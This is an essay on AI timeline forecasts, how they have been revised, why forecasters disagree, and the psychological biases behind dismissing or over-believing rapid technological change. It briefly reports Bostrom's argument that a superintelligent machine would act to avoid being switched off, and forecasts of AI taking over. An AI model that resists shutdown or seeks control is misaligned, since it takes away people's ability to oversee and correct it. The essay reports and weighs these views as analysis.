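The grade for how much AI helps programmers was probably too harsh. The AI Futures Project told a reader that *AI 2027* had overestimated this help in early 2025, before METR published a study in which AI slowed programmers down. By late 2025, the group thought the help had reached roughly the level it had originally assumed for the start of the year. Comparing that level with the original estimate showed no progress, even though AI had probably become much more useful.

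The group then changed its dates several times. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put fully automated coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. In January 2026, HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) reported that the group expected superintelligence around 2034. By April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead moved their forecasts slightly earlier again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

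The largest change came on 10 November, a few days after METR's report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. The term means roughly an AI good enough that a company would rather use only AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. Eli Lifland's previous median for this was about 2030. The group also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

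Kokotajlo's group infers from METR's report that AI has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even the group's most aggressive forecast, Kokotajlo's model-based one, put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. After overestimating progress in 2025, the group therefore underestimated it in 2026.

The November forecast draws on several methods:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
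|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in productivity that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how much each index point adds to software research | July or December 2027 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

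The full model gives the earliest date partly because it accounts for automation speeding up later progress. The date moves back when the model must also match the group's estimate of a 1.2-fold speed-up in May. The methods draw on much of the same evidence from a few months at one company, so their rough agreement is weaker support than it seems. Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly, may have made modelling errors, and could not establish why their earlier model had been wrong.

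They also calculate that AI's contribution at Anthropic is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. The 65% grade averaged many measures over 2025, while the new figure covers one measure at one company, so the two don't contradict each other.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay "Situational Awareness", which also predicted human-level AI by 2027, has a mixed record too. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) lists three of the essay's main predictions as on track, two as open and two as too early to grade. The one clear failure was the prediction that open-source models would fade.

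### The sceptics' record

Some sceptical judgements about AI have lasted only months. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) recounts that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and, two months later, "alien tools" that were "rocking the profession". Around the same time, the host of the 80,000 Hours podcast recorded a video explaining why many experts had moved their dates for human-level AI further away. By the time he published it, opinion had begun to move back towards earlier dates. Erdil's view that models were very far from doing simple software engineering on their own lasted about a year.

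Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of neuroscience, dismissed *AI 2027* as fiction and its conclusions as science-fiction nonsense, according to HotNews.ro. A scenario is fiction in a sense, but AI has progressed at 65% of the pace this one predicted, which is much closer than his dismissal suggests. Nobody has tested the part of the scenario in which AI destroys humanity.

A few people changing their minds is weak evidence about sceptics in general. The Forecasting Research Institute has better evidence from a panel of experts. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), it says recent results on AI tests suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This is a good reason to expect AI to do well on such tests sooner than the panel predicts. But the experts could be too pessimistic about test scores and still be right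 about how long AI will take to automate most jobs.

Sceptics' predictions are often hard to grade because they say what won't happen soon without saying when it will. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, however, made dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and promised to mark them every New Year for 32 years. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01*, he says he wanted to counter exaggerated expectations, such as the fear that truck-driving jobs were about to disappear. Years later, people still drive trucks for a living. So far, sceptics have been more accurate about how quickly AI will change ordinary work than about what AI will be able to do.

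### What experts expect now

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) gives the reasons behind researchers' opinions. It draws on interviews in August and September 2025 with 25 people from AI companies, universities and elsewhere. It defines an intelligence explosion as AI developing more advanced AI, faster and better each time, with exponential growth in capabilities and eventually no need for human intervention.

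Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the possibility of recursive self-improvement. But 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven people mentioned limits on compute. Fifteen distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the hard part would be telling good ideas from bad ones.

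Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require new ideas. The company researchers may know more, since they were inside the companies when earlier objections proved wrong. One said that people there remember "all the arguments people brought up at that time", which turned out to be false. But people who already believe in fast progress are also more likely to join such a company.

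The interviews can't show how common these opinions are. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and the 25 who agreed may have been unusually interested in the subject. Ten of them were found through recommendations and professional connections. Field and colleagues also counted any system able to "meaningfully contribute" to developing frontier models as AI that automates research, a definition so broad that existing systems already meet it.

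Larger surveys give later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026 and published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. It counted AI as artificial general intelligence (AGI) only if the AI was better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, who are people with strong forecasting records.

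AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, assuming scientific progress continued without major disruption. The survey is now three years old, which is a long time in this field.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training method that made ChatGPT possible and later led safety work at the US government's main AI agency, gave one of the most alarming recent forecasts. He puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at "maybe a 1/3", provided development doesn't slow down (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). He means systems much better than humans at almost everything, which people would have very little chance of controlling.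 In an earlier interview, Patel described Christiano's expectations as relatively modest, at 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040 (*Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*).

Christiano says his most obvious past mistake was expecting AI to advance more slowly than it did. Admitting this counts in his favour, but it doesn't make the new number precise. In his November lectures, published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he spoke of a high risk of AI taking over within three years. He also said that no quantitative model or set of comparable past events could give a probability, so any figure is someone's subjective opinion.

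Other forecasts fall between these extremes. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a researcher raised his probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%, and called his guesses unstable. In February 2026 METR published a simple model by Thomas Kwa that predicts 99% automation of AI research in about 2032. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, gives AI a 25% chance of being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2034.

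### Why the dates range from 2027 to 2050

These forecasts are much further apart than the opinions behind them, because people are predicting different events under different conditions.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Condition | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | A company prefers AI researchers alone to the best humans without AI | No deliberate slowdown | Probably in 2027 |
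| Christiano | AI is much better than humans at almost everything | No slowdown | About 1 in 3 within a year |
| Redwood Research | AI fully automates AI research | None given | Just under 30% by the end of 2028 |
| Kwa's model | AI automates 99% of AI research | None given | About 2032 |
| Alexander | AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | None given | 50% by 2034 |
| AI Impacts | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | No major disruption to science | 50% by 2047 |
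| Forecasting Research Institute | AI beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | AGI arrives before 2100 | Median of 2050 |

An AI system could replace researchers at an AI company and still be a poor lawyer or teacher. If superhuman AI researchers quickly produced AI that could do everything else, the forecasts in the first and last rows would be close together. If that took years of new data and practical experience, both forecasts could be right even though they are far apart. The gap between them therefore depends partly on whether people expect an intelligence explosion.

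AI may also be able to do a job long before it is actually used to do it. Alexander thinks there is only an even chance that AI will be doing half of knowledge-work jobs within ten years of becoming able to do 90% of them. His prediction of "AGI by 2034" therefore doesn't mean that offices will be empty that year.

Dates from forecasting surveys are imprecise because small changes in wording can shift them by decades. AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to fully automate every occupation, and the date for a 50% chance was 2116, 69 years later than the date for every task, even though occupations are made up of tasks. Perhaps "occupation" makes people think of jobs like surgeon or priest, while "task" makes them think of work done on a screen.

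Without its condition, the Forecasting Research Institute's median date would be later than 2050. If there is an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, and half of that probability falls before 2050, the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%, though this is approximate because medians from different people don't combine exactly. Lifland and colleagues' condition also makes their date earlier, because it excludes a deliberate slowdown, which they are urging companies and governments to bring about.

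The panel also answered about six months before METR's report, so some of its members may now expect AGI sooner. But people who read the report wouldn't necessarily all expect it in 2027. Mowshowitz, who already expected rapid progress, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at slightly under 50%, and thinks some people are treating superintelligence that year as the default when it is only a possibility. He also says much of the report's news was already clear from what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying.

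A forecast with a late median can still include some chance of an early date. The researchers in AI Impacts' survey gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2027, twenty years before their median. That 10% may matter more than the median to anyone deciding whether to prepare for an intelligence explosion.

### Who benefits from a forecast

Companies that sell AI gain when investors believe their products will soon be far more powerful. A startup founder told Field and colleagues that the leading companies "need to raise another $20 billion every year", which depends on managing investors' expectations. Other sceptical participants thought this encouraged the companies to exaggerate.

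Academics have reasons to lean the other way. In Field and colleagues' interviews, one said that colleagues treat a lack of criticism as a sign of ignorance, and another said that anyone who raises an intelligence explosion risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A company researcher thought academics feared losing funding if they discussed it. Someone who wrongly predicts an intelligence explosion may also look more foolish than someone who wrongly dismisses it, because many respected people will have dismissed it too.

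Individual forecasters have interests too. Kurzweil and Diamandis founded Singularity University, which charged executives $15,000 for nine days of training, according to IEEE Spectrum, so Kurzweil's reputation for accuracy had commercial value. The AI Futures Project gets attention for dramatic dates, but it publicly moved its dates back when progress seemed slower and lost some credibility as a result.

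Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and runs the Alignment Research Center, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). His forecast makes safety research like his seem more important, but his call for a slowdown goes against OpenAI's commercial interests, and he says he speaks only for himself.

These incentives are reasons to distrust confident numbers from either side, but they don't show which side is right. Predictions with specific dates help more. Anthropic predicted extremely powerful AI by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* predicts that this will be clearly false by mid-2027.

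## Why people dismiss distant technological change

People who expect rapid AI progress often say that everyone else misunderstands growth. Kurzweil blames the "intuitive linear view", his name for the assumption that change will continue at its recent pace. Psychologists have good evidence that people underestimate exponential growth. They have much weaker evidence for two other popular explanations: that people think about distant events too abstractly, and that they believe the important changes are already over. Very little of this research is about AI.

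### Underestimating exponential growth

In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published the experiment that started research on how people misjudge exponential growth. They showed people an index of air pollution that rose over five years from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked what it would be five years later. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the index would reach about 22,000 if the pattern continued. Ninety percent of participants guessed less than half of that.

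According to *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, people behave as if the quantity grows by a constant percentage, but one far smaller than the real rate, so their guesses didn't follow an exactly straight line. The model multiplies the true exponent by a number that is typically below 0.2. For a quantity that doubles at every step, this means expecting growth of less than 15% per step.

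People underestimate exponential growth, but the size of the error depends on how the numbers are presented. Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, found that the error was considerably smaller when a series fell instead of rising. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, asked 521 people to extend trends in scatterplots. Participants extended straight lines accurately but underestimated exponential curves, so poor graph reading alone doesn't explain the error.

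People make the same mistake with money. In *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* (2011), most participants expected savings to grow in a straight line over 40 years. At 7% interest compounded annually, $1,000 becomes nearly $15,000 in that time. Adding the first year's gain of $70 every year would give only $3,800. Even an advanced education in mathematics doesn't reliably prevent the error, according to *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*.

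A participant in 1975 could also have had a good reason to give a low answer. The "correct" answer assumed that pollution would keep rising at the same rate, but the participant might have expected governments to act long before the index reached 22,000.

*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) avoided this problem by asking about the past. In March 2020, Americans estimated the country's total coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. They underestimated the growth by 45.7% on average. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they misjudged how fast cases grew rather than how common the virus was. Conservatives made a larger error than liberals, which suggests that people's politics and sources of news also matter.

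### Ways to reduce the error

A short warning can help people estimate exponential growth. In a second experiment, Lammers and colleagues told some participants that many people wrongly imagine that cases rise at a steady pace, and that cases were doubling every three days. These participants estimated the growth more accurately and were more supportive of social distancing.

In a third experiment, participants learned the current number of cases and the three-day doubling time, then estimated the total 15 days later. Fifteen days is five doublings, so the total should be 32 times the current number. Half the participants worked towards the answer in three-day steps, and their final estimates were 173% higher than those of people who guessed in one go. They also supported social distancing more, although the statistical evidence for this was much weaker.

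Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, found that people's estimates of exponential growth depended heavily on how the growth was described. Participants estimated how many people would have a disease after 30 days, starting from 974 cases. Some learned the daily growth rate and others the doubling time, which describes nearly the same growth.

| What participants learned | Correct answer | Median guess |
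|---|---|---|
| Cases grow 9% a day | 12,923 | 5,000 |
| Cases double every 8 days | 13,105 | 15,000 |
| Cases grow 26% a day | 999,253 | 15,000 |
| Cases double every 3 days | 997,376 | 256,000 |

Describing growth in doubling times nearly eliminated the error for slow growth, but the median guess for fast growth was still only about a quarter of the correct answer.

Logarithmic charts, on which each doubling takes up the same height, may help people anticipate exponential growth better. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* describes an experiment with 122 people in which predictions from such charts came close to the correct values, while predictions from ordinary charts were far too low.

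Knowing about the bias isn't enough to prevent it. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, 83% of one group and 91% of another thought other participants would underestimate the number of cases. Most were right, but they also underestimated the number themselves.

### When a straight line is the better guess

A quantity that doubles every seven months, as the length of software tasks that AI can complete did for several years, doubles about 8.6 times in five years and grows about 380-fold. A straight line through the first doubling adds the starting amount every seven months, which gives less than 10-fold growth over the same period. If the AI could complete one-hour tasks at the start, it would complete tasks of more than two months of full-time work under the doubling forecast, but only a little over a day's work under the straight-line forecast.

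The doubling time matters even more than the choice between linear and exponential growth, so someone who understands exponential growth perfectly can still be very wrong about the future. If the quantity doubled every four months, it would grow 32,768-fold in five years. That is 86 times the forecast based on a seven-month doubling time, which is 40 times the straight-line forecast.

Real exponential growth also tends to slow down as it approaches a limit, such as when an epidemic runs out of people to infect or a product runs out of new customers. Schonger and Sele note that a logistic model may therefore be more suitable over the long run. In this model, a quantity x grows at the rate r × (1 − x/K), where r is the growth rate without a limit and K is the ceiling. Growth is almost exponential while x is small, then slows towards zero as x approaches K.

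The table gives the size of the quantity as a multiple of its starting value, using the seven-month doubling time.

| After | Straight line | Steady doubling | Ceiling of 20 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.7 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| 2 years | 4.4 | 10.8 | 7.2 | 10.7 |
| 3 years | 6.1 | 35 | 13 | 34 |
| 4 years | 7.9 | 116 | 17 | 104 |
| 5 years | 9.6 | 380 | 19 | 276 |

If the ceiling is 20, the straight line is the better guess from the third year on. After five years it is too low by a factor of two, while steady doubling is too high by a factor of 20. If the ceiling is 1,000, steady doubling is much better. But after one year the two ceilings give 2.9 and 3.3, a difference that noisy measurements could easily hide, so we can't tell from early data which forecast to trust.

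The pandemic gave examples of both mistakes. *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* praises people who took COVID seriously when there were only about 300 known cases outside China, because they looked at the growth and not the total. They were right, but that growth rate didn't last. By the end of March 2020, the United States had about 200,000 cases. If cases had kept doubling every three days, the whole population would have caught the virus by early May, but the confirmed total by then was a little over a million. Assuming a constant 25,000 or so new cases a day, the pace in late March, would have given a close estimate.

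Growth slowed partly because people stayed at home, many of them because they had seen the exponential forecasts. A useful forecast can turn out wrong because people act on it. The same could happen with AI forecasts if companies or governments slow development.

Kurzweil knows that individual technologies level off, and he argues that a new one then takes over, as transistors did when vacuum tubes could shrink no further. This has long been true of computing, but somebody had to invent each replacement, and a trend line can't show that the next one exists.

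### Does the future feel too abstract?

The psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman proposed construal level theory, which predicts that people think more abstractly about anything that feels far away. For example, people think of a wedding next year as a celebration of a couple's love, but the day before it they think about what to wear and how to get there. Things can feel far away because they are distant in time or space, because they are unlikely, or because they involve people very different from us. The economist Robin Hanson has used the theory in blog posts to explain why people think differently about the far future. If the theory is right, people might treat superintelligence in 2035 as a vague idea that has nothing to do with their own job or mortgage.

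The theory has done badly in recent tests. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, collected data from 11,775 people in 78 laboratories. In the experiment on time, 2,941 participants imagined doing 19 ordinary things, such as making a list, either tomorrow or next year. For each activity they chose between a concrete description of how people do it (writing things down) and an abstract one of why (getting organised). Those who imagined next year chose the abstract description 9.41 times on average, compared with 9.09 for those who imagined tomorrow. The difference was 0.08 standard deviations, whereas the original 1998 experiment found 0.92.

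Distance in space and low probability had no clear effect. People did say that next year felt further away than tomorrow, so the experiment changed how distant the events seemed, but it barely changed how abstractly people thought about them. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), presented at a conference of the Society for the Improvement of Psychological Science, similarly found that 19 of 20 published experiments failed to replicate when repeated with 6,513 people in total.

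Calderon and colleagues used only one measure of abstraction, their participants were mostly young, and next year isn't very distant compared with 2045. The theory might hold up better for technologies decades away, but there is currently little reason to rely on it. Even if it were true, it wouldn't clearly predict that people dismiss distant technology. In early work on the theory, people planning for the distant future paid more attention to how desirable something was and less to how feasible. That could just as easily make people too optimistic about brain uploading.

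### Do people think change is over?

Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) proposed in *The End of History Illusion* that people of every age think they have changed a lot but will change little from now on. They recruited most of their more than 19,000 participants through the website of a French television programme. In the first study, 7,519 adults filled in a personality questionnaire as they were at the time, then again either as they had been ten years earlier or as they expected to be ten years later. People predicting their next ten years expected less change than people ten years older remembered over the same period of life.

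The illusion could also cost people money. In a smaller study of 170 people, some said they would pay $129 on average to see their current favourite band in ten years, while others said they would pay $80 to see the band that had been their favourite ten years earlier.

Jarrett (2013), in *The "end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that Quoidbach and colleagues hadn't followed anyone over time, so people might have remembered too much change instead of predicting too little. Quoidbach and colleagues had compared their results with a separate American study that did follow people and found that the remembered amount of change was realistic, but that study used a different personality test.

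Jarrett also pointed out that people may expect to change without knowing how. Someone who is equally likely to become one point more or one point less outgoing will change by one point, but their best prediction is no change. A group of perfect forecasters would therefore seem to have the illusion. Quoidbach and colleagues partly answered this by asking 1,163 people how much they had changed or would change "as a person", and found the same pattern.

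Later research on life satisfaction followed the same people over time. *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'* (Busseri and Harris, 2020) compared 2,390 Americans' predictions with how satisfied they were about nine years later. Only 36% had expected too little change, while 38% were accurate and 26% had expected too much. Quoidbach and colleagues replied that the average person's satisfaction changed more than predicted. Busseri and Harris found the same when they ignored whether satisfaction rose or fell (an average change of 0.97 points, against a predicted 0.82). But when they took direction into account, people on average had expected too much improvement. The illusion may be real for some people and some traits, but it isn't a general rule about how people see their future.

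None of these studies covered technology. Jarrett wondered whether the illusion would extend to human culture, which the experiments didn't test. One of Quoidbach and colleagues' explanations would apply to technology, however. They suggest that people may find it hard to imagine how they will change and conclude that they won't. A person who can't picture life with superintelligent machines could make the same mistake, though nobody has shown that this is why people doubt such machines will exist.

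### Experiments about AI

Meikle and Bonner tested the link to AI more directly in *Unaware and Unaccepting*. In two experiments, they asked several hundred Americans to imagine AI decades from now. They concluded that people underestimate AI because of exponential growth bias, and that people reject the unpleasant implications of fast progress even when they predicted the growth rate themselves.

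The experiments can show that people's conclusions don't match their own predictions of growth, but not that people underestimate AI's abilities decades from now, because nobody knows what those abilities will be. Misunderstanding exponential growth is only one possible explanation for the mismatch. Someone might expect computers to become a million times faster and still doubt that speed alone would make them more intelligent than people. Thorstad, who understands exponential growth, makes much the same argument.

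Even people explaining exponential growth can get it wrong. The University of Kansas announcement of the research, *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds* (2024), gives the value of a penny doubled 64 times as more than $184 billion. The correct figure is about $184 quadrillion, a million times as much.

People may also misjudge AI because they compare it with a person. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) hypothesizes that people judge AI by the features of a task that matter for humans. If so, they may assume that a system that fails at simple arithmetic can't do advanced mathematics, or that one that wins a mathematics medal can run an office.

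Better evidence may come from *Anticipating AI*, a registered experiment on beliefs about technological progress and what people choose to learn. The researchers have kept its design secret so that participants don't find out about it.

### From a bias to a forecast

Several writers have used these findings to argue that AI will advance faster than people think. *Empiricists vs extrapolators*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, calls repeated underestimates of AI progress "exponential blindness". *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) repeats the physicist Albert Bartlett's view that humanity's greatest weakness is its inability to understand the exponential function. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) extends a seven-month doubling time to predict that AI will be roughly 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4 by 2030, but notes that the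 trend may not apply to real-world tasks.

People can doubt a claim because of a bias, and the claim can still be false. Suppose a fraudster offers an investment that pays 1% a day. At that rate, $1,000 would become almost $38,000 in a year, and most people would guess far less. Someone who turns it down because the profit sounds too small has misjudged exponential growth, but is still right to turn it down because the payments will stop.

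The experiments also give people the growth rate, or enough data to work it out. But the main dispute about an intelligence explosion is over what the growth rate will be, how long it will last and whether the thing that is growing matters. The economists who doubt an explosion estimate the terms of growth equations, so a bias in quick guesses does not explain their doubts well. It may better explain why people who have thought about the subject only briefly find the idea ridiculous.

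In a 2007 essay on the "absurdity heuristic", Yudkowsky argued that people treat whatever sounds absurd as improbable, although much of the present would have sounded absurd to people in the past. This is a good reason to look at the evidence before dismissing a strange prediction. But most strange predictions are wrong. If five in every hundred come true, someone who rejects them all will be right 95% of the time but will miss the five that matter. Yudkowsky warned in another essay that "reversed stupidity is not intelligence", meaning that a claim doesn't become true because people reject it for bad reasons.

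Amara's law, named after the forecaster Roy Amara, is the saying that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. It is popular with believers but at least as useful to sceptics, since it is a reason to distrust anyone who expects superintelligence next year. It is also very hard to disprove because it doesn't define the short run or the long run, so supporters of a failed prediction can always say that not enough time has passed. People also tend to illustrate it with technologies that succeeded, such as the internet, and forget the ones that never did what their inventors hoped.

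### Biases that make people believe too much

Adding detail can make a prediction more convincing while making it less likely to be true. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the chance that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The two events together can't be more likely than the suspension, which could happen with or without an invasion. But the average estimate was 0.47% for both events and 0.14% for the suspension.

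A scenario such as *AI 2027* can lead to the same error. It describes events month by month, including what happens inside a fictional company, and each step makes the next feel natural. If a story depends on five events, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has only a 33% chance. The broader claim that AI will become superintelligent is more likely than any one such story, because it could also come true in other ways.

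Personal stories may be especially persuasive. *The As-If Machine* (2026) describes an AI tool that helps people write about how a policy could affect their own lives. An experiment on science funding used the scenario of a 14-month wait to see a specialist because of cuts to medical training grants. The researchers compared this with a story about a girl whose cancer was cured, and with using the tool to write about unrelated subjects, such as meeting a celebrity. According to the paper's full title, such scenarios make distant policy risks feel close. But a skilled writer or an AI system can also make an unlikely future feel close.

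People's estimates of AI risk can change considerably in a single evening. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a talk and discussion at Harvard. Their median estimate of the existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%, and people who knew less about the subject beforehand changed their minds more. They may have learned good new arguments, as the researchers suggest, or they may have responded to a persuasive speaker. A before-and-after survey also can't show whether 70% is closer to the truth than 50%.

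People also expect work to finish sooner than it does. In 1994 the psychologists Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked university students when they would finish their theses. On average, the students predicted about 34 days and took about 56. Even when they assumed everything would go as badly as possible, they predicted only about 49. Engineers who predict when they will have automated their own jobs could easily make the same mistake.

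Some people overestimate, rather than dismiss, what AI already does for them. In an experiment with 1,237 people, participants expected AI help to make simple mental tasks significantly faster, but the tasks took about as long with AI as without it. They didn't make the same mistake when they imagined help from another person. This is one reason to be careful with surveys in which staff estimate their own productivity.

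Wishful thinking can lead people to dismiss superintelligent AI or to expect it. Meikle argues that most people don't want AI to become more intelligent than humans, so they persuade themselves that it won't. But someone with an incurable illness may badly want superintelligent medicine, and someone who hopes to upload their mind wants that technology to arrive in time. Before attributing a belief to wishful thinking, we therefore need to know what the person who holds it wants.

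The religion scholar Robert Geraci made a deeper version of this criticism in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He compared the predictions of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec with Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. In both, people are unhappy with the limits of the present world and expect a far better one to replace it soon, where they will live in new, perfected bodies. Kurzweil's merger fits this pattern closely, since it promises an end to ageing and death within the lifetime of many of his readers.

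The comparison with religion helps explain why the idea appeals to people. It also gives a reason to check the predicted dates carefully, because religious groups have often wrongly predicted the end of the world. But it can't show that the technology won't work, since people dreamed of flying like angels long before anyone built an aeroplane. The comparison is also much weaker when applied to Chan and colleagues, who don't promise eternal life and write mostly about compute, research labour and diminishing returns. Dismissing their argument because it sounds religious would be another case of judging a claim by what it resembles.

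### Correcting for both

A reader can convert a growth rate into a doubling time, then write down the result and date of each doubling. This method worked for Lammers and colleagues and takes a few minutes. Repeating the calculation with a shorter and a longer doubling time is also worthwhile.

If a company spends $10 billion a year on computing and doubles that every year, it will be spending about $10 trillion a year after ten years, nearly a tenth of what the world economy now produces. The doubling will almost certainly stop before then. Judging the prediction therefore means estimating whether AI would reach the predicted ability before the money, chips or electricity ran out.

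The best protection against being swayed by a detailed scenario is to write down the general claim and estimate its probability before reading the story. Afterwards, a reader can write an equally detailed story in which progress stalls, perhaps because experiments stay slow or investors lose patience, and see whether it feels just as convincing. Breaking the original story into steps also helps, but it can make a prediction look too unlikely. Ten steps at 80% each give only 11%, and someone who wanted to dismiss the prediction could always add more. The steps should be ones the claim needs, and each probability should assume that the earlier steps have happened.

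Readers' hopes and fears still influence their judgment. They can resist that influence more easily if they decide in advance what would count as evidence against their own view, as Clark and Brooks did when they put dates on their predictions.

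## How the predictions entered mainstream debate

The comparison between the singularity and religion began as a joke. According to SF Encyclopedia, a character in Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998) calls the singularity "the Rapture for nerds". Many evangelical Christians believe that in the Rapture, Jesus will lift the faithful to heaven and leave everyone else behind. Critics were still making the comparison twenty years later.

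### Ridicule and curiosity

In June 2008 the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum published a special report on the singularity, and several contributors were scathing. *Singular Simplicity* (Nordmann, 2008) attacked the story of the singularity, which its subheading called simple "and wrong". In *The Consciousness Conundrum*, the science writer John Horgan argued that the brain is far too complex to copy soon. In a passage that Andrew Sullivan's blog quoted, Horgan called the singularity "a religious rather than a scientific vision" and contrasted it with serious problems such as poverty and climate change. Ever since, critics have accused believers of distracting people from present problems.

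Much of the mockery was about immortality. *Waiting for the Rapture*, the IEEE Spectrum introduction, said everyone could sense that Kurzweil was wrong about living indefinitely. But it also predicted that computers would become "ridiculously powerful" and that electronics would fuse with biology, and said the fixation on death unfortunately got in the way of a real argument.

Some scientists thought they had better things to work on. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explained that he didn't spend his life on the singularity, or on the hardest problem in his own field, because much easier questions came first. That is a sensible way to choose a research topic, but it doesn't show whether the prediction is true.

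Kurzweil's date for the singularity reached the cover of Time in February 2011, under the headline "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal". Just over a year earlier, GQ had advertised its own story on the subject with the words "Now Things Get Really Freaky", under a picture of Rihanna. In Time (2011), Lev Grossman wrote that the singularity was "not a fringe idea" and asked readers to suppress their "intellectual gag reflex". He also described the previous year's Singularity Summit as a blend of Davos and a UFO convention. Big Think's *Will You Live Forever?* called the Time cover the most mainstream endorsement so far.

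Existing AI did little to justify this respect. Grossman acknowledged that each system could master only one narrow task. But the idea had gained rich and respected supporters. NASA hosted Kurzweil's Singularity University, Google had sponsored it, and Bill Gates had praised Kurzweil's forecasts. Horgan's *Singularity Schtick*, a blog post for Scientific American, warned readers not to be taken in just because technology tycoons and the New York Times were. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Isn't It Time to Focus on the Real Future?* repeated in its title the charge that the idea was a distraction.

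The ridicule continued even among people who wrote fiction about the singularity. In *dude you broke the future* (2018), the novelist Charles Stross gave up on it as an explanation of anything, because "if it looks like a religion it's probably a religion". He saw little sign of humanlike AI and thought people were instead getting software that optimises itself and defies human understanding, which would worry many of today's believers as much as humanlike AI would.

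### Hawking and Bostrom

In 2014 public debate shifted from immortality to the dangers of AI. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a dense book from a university press, became a bestseller. He argued that a machine with almost any goal would have reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off, so people might get only one chance to build a superintelligent machine safely. Elon Musk recommended the book and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes".

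In May of that year, the physicist Stephen Hawking and three other scientists wrote in the Independent that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. In December, Hawking told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". He said it would redesign itself ever faster, while slow biological evolution held humans back. Hawking, one of the most famous scientists in the world, was making Good's 1965 argument on the news.

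Hawking had no company to promote and wasn't promising anyone eternal life, so the old jokes didn't apply to him. But he wasn't an AI researcher, and some AI researchers found the warnings absurd. Andrew Ng, who had led large AI projects at Google and Baidu, compared the fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. His comparison depends on superhuman AI being very far away, which was the point in dispute.

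### The open letters

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, which let millions of people judge for themselves what AI could do. Over the next few years, supporters of restraint published letters and statements that asked for very different things.

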